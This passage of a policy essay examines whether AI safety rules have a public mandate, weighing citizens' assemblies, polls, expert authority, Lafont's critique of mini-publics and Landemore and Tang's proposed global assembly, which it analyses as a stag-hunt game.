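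In the white paper for the Citizens' Track, Davies argues that AI governance without public engagement will lack legitimacy and risk a public backlash. These are separate dangers, since people may never protest against an illegitimate rule they haven't heard of, and may revolt against a rule that a parliament properly adopted.

*Democratizing AI Governance* (Ter-Minassian, 2025) cites experimental evidence that inclusive consultation can make regulation more legitimate. But an authority could then make a rule look legitimate by consulting the public and ignoring the answers, a danger Petit and Oleart call citizenwashing. Claudia Chwalisz, the founder of DemocracyNext, raises the same worry about deliberations that AI companies commission (*Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance*, DemocracyNext's summary of her speech). The companies choose the questions and don't have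 to follow the advice, so she asks whether such exercises are democratic oversight or "sophisticated forms of legitimacy-seeking".

### The argument that there is no mandate

A critic of frontier safety policy could argue that the public should authorise strict rules on AI, because such rules disadvantage everyone in some way, for example by delaying new medicines. Hardly anybody brings up loss of control when organisers ask the public about AI, so the critic could conclude that rules to prevent it have no mandate. On this view, the rules mainly serve the people who want them: experts, whose field gains money and attention, and large companies, which can afford to comply when smaller rivals can't.

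The weakest step in the argument is inferring that people reject action on loss of control because they didn't mention it. Parents consulted about school lunches won't mention fire doors, but they don't want the school to remove the doors. None of the six consultations asked participants directly whether governments should act against loss of control. The closest result to a rejection came from the OpenAI exercise, where an ambiguous comparison of AI to nuclear weapons scored low. In the French consultation, the idea that mentioned loss of control was popular.

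Public silence about the risk of losing control of AI doesn't imply consent. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, describe a new campaign called Team Human as a public movement for an international agreement to slow AI down. The campaign can speak for its members, but not for everyone who has never attended an assembly where the risk came up.

Only some rules need their own mandate from the public. Food regulators limit aflatoxin, a poison that mould produces in nuts, although very few voters have heard of it. Legislators gave the regulators a general power to keep food safe, and nobody thinks they need a separate mandate for each poison. A duty to report AI incidents can rest on the same kind of authority because it places little burden on the public. But a cap on how capable AI may become could delay treatments and raise prices, so people can reasonably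 expect a say in it.

A regulation may be right even if some companies profit from it, as makers of fire doors profit from fire regulations. The critic has a better point about details, because a company that helps write a rule can choose the threshold at which it applies, who may do the audits and when it takes effect, and the public is unlikely to notice.

### Surveys, specialists and parliaments

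Supporters of frontier rules can reply that surveys provide the mandate. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, in which 55% to 77% of Americans said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Austin cites a poll in which 63% supported a pause in AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place, and another in which 86% supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". The last result is the most useful, because respondents were told that the standards might slow development. The 63% who supported a pause may include people who mostly object to a data centre near their home.

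But this support is shallow, in that few people rank AI among their main political concerns, and people asked about "safety standards" aren't told which danger the standards are for. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, thinks polls can give only broad indications of what the public wants. They show that most Americans would accept some regulation of AI, but not whether the same people would accept a shutdown order for a model that their hospital uses.

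Another reply is that specialists usually notice unfamiliar hazards first. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases from spray cans and refrigerators could damage the ozone layer. No citizens' panel would have thought of this by itself, yet governments agreed in 1987 to cut production of the gases, and few people now think they lacked a mandate. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) similarly writes that people in the AI industry could see where the technology was heading when it still looked to most policymakers like another consumer app.

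Unlike Molina and Rowland, who did not sell spray cans, experts on AI's dangers may depend on the industry they study. Experts choose which hazards to study, and their funders influence the choice. *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) warns that the AI industry increasingly funds universities. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics*, AI companies have also funded research on AI and democracy, inspired by ideas about sortition and deliberation. So the industry may be funding some of the research on its dangers and some of the research on how to consult the public about them. This doesn't make the findings false, but it is a reason to let others check them.

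Experts are also better at estimating a risk than at deciding how much of it people should accept. In the COVID-19 pandemic, epidemiologists could estimate how many infections a lockdown would prevent, but they had no special knowledge of how many months of school that was worth. Yet the case for expert leadership that Ter-Minassian sets out uses the pandemic as an example of expertise necessarily overriding public opinion. Altman made a judgment about how much risk to accept when he said, in an interview Austin quotes, that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI. He may be right, but knowing how to build AI doesn't qualify him to decide that for everyone.

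*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that assemblies consider values and acceptable risk and leave technical diagnosis to experts. They could set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and afterwards review whether officials kept to them. This approach would suit California's proposed power to shut down a model. Residents could decide beforehand how long hospitals should have to switch to another system, so nobody would need to convene them when an agent escapes.

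This also mostly solves the problem of speed. Ter-Minassian notes that AI development outpaces democratic decision-making, while DemocracyNext's *AI governance* treats the slowness of deliberation as a possible advantage because it may leave time to consider safety. The People's Panel in London took six weeks to organise, so an assembly could just about fit into the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants between generations of models. It could not meet again for every new model, and a general rule would be more useful.

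The third reply is that elected bodies can authorise action by themselves. A law on loss of control that a parliament has passed has a mandate even if no citizens' panel asked for it. This disproves the claim that all frontier policy lacks a mandate, because California's legislature passed SB 53 and the EU's institutions adopted the AI Act. The reply doesn't apply to the White House accord or the Paris Call, which are voluntary texts rather than laws. Also, when people vote on other issues, their votes reveal very little about how they want their government to handle AI.

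### Landemore and Tang's global assembly

Hélène Landemore, the political theorist who criticised "doomism", and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, want citizens to help set the speed of AI development. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) had already recommended sortition for governing AI. Landemore and Tang's proposal, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), came out eleven days after Amodei first called for a slowdown. Altman and Elon Musk had agreed with Amodei within hours, and by the time the proposal came out, the employees' letter had more than 1,300 signatures. Landemore and Tang ask why the race continues if so many of the people running it want to slow down.

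Their answer comes from game theory. In a stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but each of them could leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. All of them prefer the stag, and a hunter leaves only if he expects another to leave first. For AI, the stag is a shared slowdown long enough to make the technology safe, and the hare is the lead a company or country gets by racing on alone.

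Suppose that two countries each choose whether to pace or race, with these payoffs for one of them:

| | The rival paces | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 6 | 4 |

If a country expects its rival to pace, it should pace too, because pacing is then worth 10 and racing 6. If it expects the rival to race, it should race, because racing is then worth 4 and pacing nothing. If p is the probability that the rival paces, pacing is worth 10p and racing is worth 6p + 4(1 − p), so pacing is better whenever p is above one half. Each country will therefore slow down without being forced to if it is confident enough that the other will too, which is why Landemore and Tang look for an assurance mechanism instead of a world authority.

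They contrast this with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Which game the countries are in depends on how dangerous they think racing is. Suppose winning the race alone is worth 12 and a tied race 8, but both are worth nothing if racing ends in catastrophe. A government that puts the chance of catastrophe at one half then values these outcomes at 6 and 4, as in the table. A government that puts it at 5% values them at 11.4 and 7.6. Since 11.4 is more than the 10 it would get if both sides paced, it will race even if it is certain that its rival is pacing. With these numbers, a government will race against a pacing rival if it puts the chance of catastrophe below one in six.

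Rugaber and colleagues report that when Trump was asked about cooperation with China on AI, he said, "we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?" Better assurance about China's behaviour wouldn't change the mind of someone who reasons like this. He would first have to believe, as Landemore and Tang do, that a lead in AI could ruin the country that has it, and Trump doesn't seem to. Landemore and Tang's proposal therefore depends on leaders taking the risk of catastrophe seriously, and can't by itself persuade them to.

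Landemore and Tang think that assuring governments requires verification and a witness whom all sides find credible. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators, who could check whether a company is keeping to its pace, nearly the same access as employees. But the companies engage these evaluators and define the risk thresholds, so a rival company has little reason to feel reassured, and a rival government has even less. Landemore and Tang want the witness to be a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of both laboratories and national governments.

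Members of such an assembly couldn't inspect a model themselves. Presumably they would question the evaluators in public, as a jury hears expert witnesses. They would have the advantage of gaining nothing from either side's lead, but it would be hard to keep the assembly independent of governments. The organisers could not recruit people in China without the Chinese government's permission, and other countries might doubt that Chinese members were free to criticise their government. The US government could have similar suspicions about whoever paid for the assembly.

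Independence from the companies is also hard to achieve if time is short. A month earlier, Landemore had proposed a three-stage global consultation that would start on the companies' own platforms, because no one else can reach a billion people quickly. In the first stage, companies would use their chatbots to ask users what AI should do and never do, and use AI models to turn the answers into a draft within months. In the second, people would deliberate online. In the third, national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would eventually lead to a global assembly, ideally convened by the United Nations. Landemore concedes that the first draft would have limited legitimacy, and that the values expressed in AI models' answers are often more extreme than those of the average person in the countries surveyed. A company's model would also be an unreliable source on what people think of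 that company.

The result would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments face consequences for violating. Those consequences took decades to develop, and a government deciding this year whether to trust its rival can't wait that long.

### Lafont's objection

The philosopher Cristina Lafont raises a more basic problem in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). She argues that if a mini-public makes decisions, everyone else has to defer to it blindly, because they haven't heard the speakers or taken part in the discussions, and they can't vote the members out if they dislike the result.

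Defenders of mini-publics usually argue that the members are people like everyone else, so their conclusions are what the public would think if it had the time. Lafont replies that members may resemble the public at the start, but the purpose of the process is to change what they think. If it works, they no longer have the same opinions as the public. Members may also disagree among themselves, and citizens who did not take part cannot know which side they would have joined.

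Members of the Belgian panel came to trust AI more, but a Belgian who still distrusts AI has no obvious reason to adopt their new opinion. The Swiss assembly is a harder case for anyone who wants governments to prevent loss of control, because it made no proposal on the subject. If other residents should defer to the assembly, they should drop the subject too. Someone who rejects that conclusion can't consistently ask people to defer to a future assembly on the grounds that it takes loss of control seriously.

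People often defer to juries and parliaments, but courts can correct juries and voters can replace parliaments. Landemore's referendums would partly answer the objection by letting everyone vote on what the assemblies proposed. But most voters would not have heard the arguments, which is the problem the assemblies were meant to solve.

Lafont does not reject mini-publics altogether. She thinks they can help inform public debate, warn of problems and challenge decisions, as long as other citizens remain free to disagree. On this view, Landemore and Tang's assembly would be fairly safe if it only reported what it had learned and gave its reasons. It would be less safe if it set the pace of AI for eight billion people, and the title of their essay suggests that they want it to do that as well.

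### The Citizens' Track at the United Nations

The Citizens' Track on AI, the campaign to connect community assemblies to global talks, would involve many more people and ask for less deference. At the end of July, Davies and the campaign's other supporters published recommendations for the next UN dialogue on AI, and in September they held workshops to design a toolkit for communities to run their own assemblies. The supporters include Missions Publiques, one of the consultancies behind the Belgian panel.

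Connected by Data, one of the campaign's organisers, had considered several models. Its *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) includes a network of local dialogues that contribute to a global report, digital platforms for large-scale consultation, and an expert body with money to commission deliberation from existing assemblies. Its example of the last model is a standing climate assembly that examines the environmental effects of AI. The expert body could also pay an existing assembly to spend a weekend on loss of control, though experts would then be choosing the question.

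Local dialogues fit Lafont's view better, because people discuss AI themselves instead of accepting what a distant group decided. But they are less suited to bringing up loss of control, because a community that talks about AI in its own schools and workplaces will probably raise the same worries as the assemblies in Belgium and Switzerland.

How the campaign combines the local results will also matter. Suppose that 200 communities each hold an assembly of 20 people and that, as in the earlier example, 2% of people rank loss of control as their biggest worry. About 66 of the assemblies would have at least one such member. If all those members got the subject into their local reports, it would appear in a global summary of topics raised by at least a tenth of assemblies, but not in a summary of topics raised by most of them. Delegates at the UN who read the second summary would conclude that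 the world's communities weren't worried about losing control of AI.

In *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, an essay series from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, Micah Sifry and Aaron Maniam warn that unless an institution has committed to using the results, online platforms can attract plenty of participation without giving anyone real influence. This applies to both the Citizens' Track and Landemore's online consultation. The UN dialogue is a forum for discussion, so even a government that listened carefully would not have to do anything.

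### Hearing about the risk without being steered

An assembly can't weigh a danger that nobody mentions. But if organisers convene one because they are worried about loss of control, members may feel they are expected to worry too.

France's Citizens' Convention on Climate, which began in 2019, had this difficulty with a less disputed subject. Its 150 members were chosen by lot to propose ways of cutting greenhouse gas emissions. Ter-Minassian reports that they sometimes felt experts were steering them, especially when the advice conflicted with their own priorities. Activists also lobbied members near the venue. They raised useful issues that the programme had overlooked, but this lobbying gave the most influence to people who were willing to wait outside.

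Organisers could reduce steering by letting others choose some of the speakers. Researchers who think loss of control is a serious danger and researchers who think it is far-fetched could each nominate one. Organisers who pick both may unintentionally choose a weak advocate for the view they find less convincing. Each side could also check the information kit for mistakes before members read it. All speakers should say who funds them.

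Members need to hear from more than one sceptic, because someone who believes that AI can't escape human control has little in common with someone who believes it could but would rather deal with discrimination first. They also need to hear what people would lose in a slowdown. Amodei, who now argues for a slowdown, writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

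AI Impacts' confusing experiments with arguments and counterarguments suggest that the order of speakers can matter too. Organisers could split the members into two halves that hear the same speakers in opposite orders. If the halves then disagree, members have probably been reacting to whoever spoke last, and they need more time before anyone drafts a recommendation.

The wording of the question can steer participants. Asking "How fast should frontier AI advance?" puts loss of control on the agenda, but it assumes that somebody should control the speed. Participants asked "What, if anything, should governments require of companies that build the most capable AI?" can answer with anything from a ban to no new rules.

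Members should also be able to change the question. Chwalisz complains that AI companies exclude key questions from the deliberations they commission, and governments can do the same. A commissioner could promise in advance to answer any question that members add, without promising to do what they recommend. Keeping that modest promise would do more for an assembly's legitimacy than making a larger one and breaking it. President Macron promised to submit the climate convention's proposals "without a filter", and his government then weakened several of them.

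The assembly could discuss any subject that a quarter of its members want to discuss, and still require 75% support for recommendations. Requiring a majority vote to add a subject would be too strict, since it would exclude worries that many members have but few put first. In Lausanne, a quarter would have been ten of the 40 members. If the members resembled the survey respondents, about 16 had already named uncontrolled AI as a priority, so they could have put it on the agenda without any speaker suggesting it.
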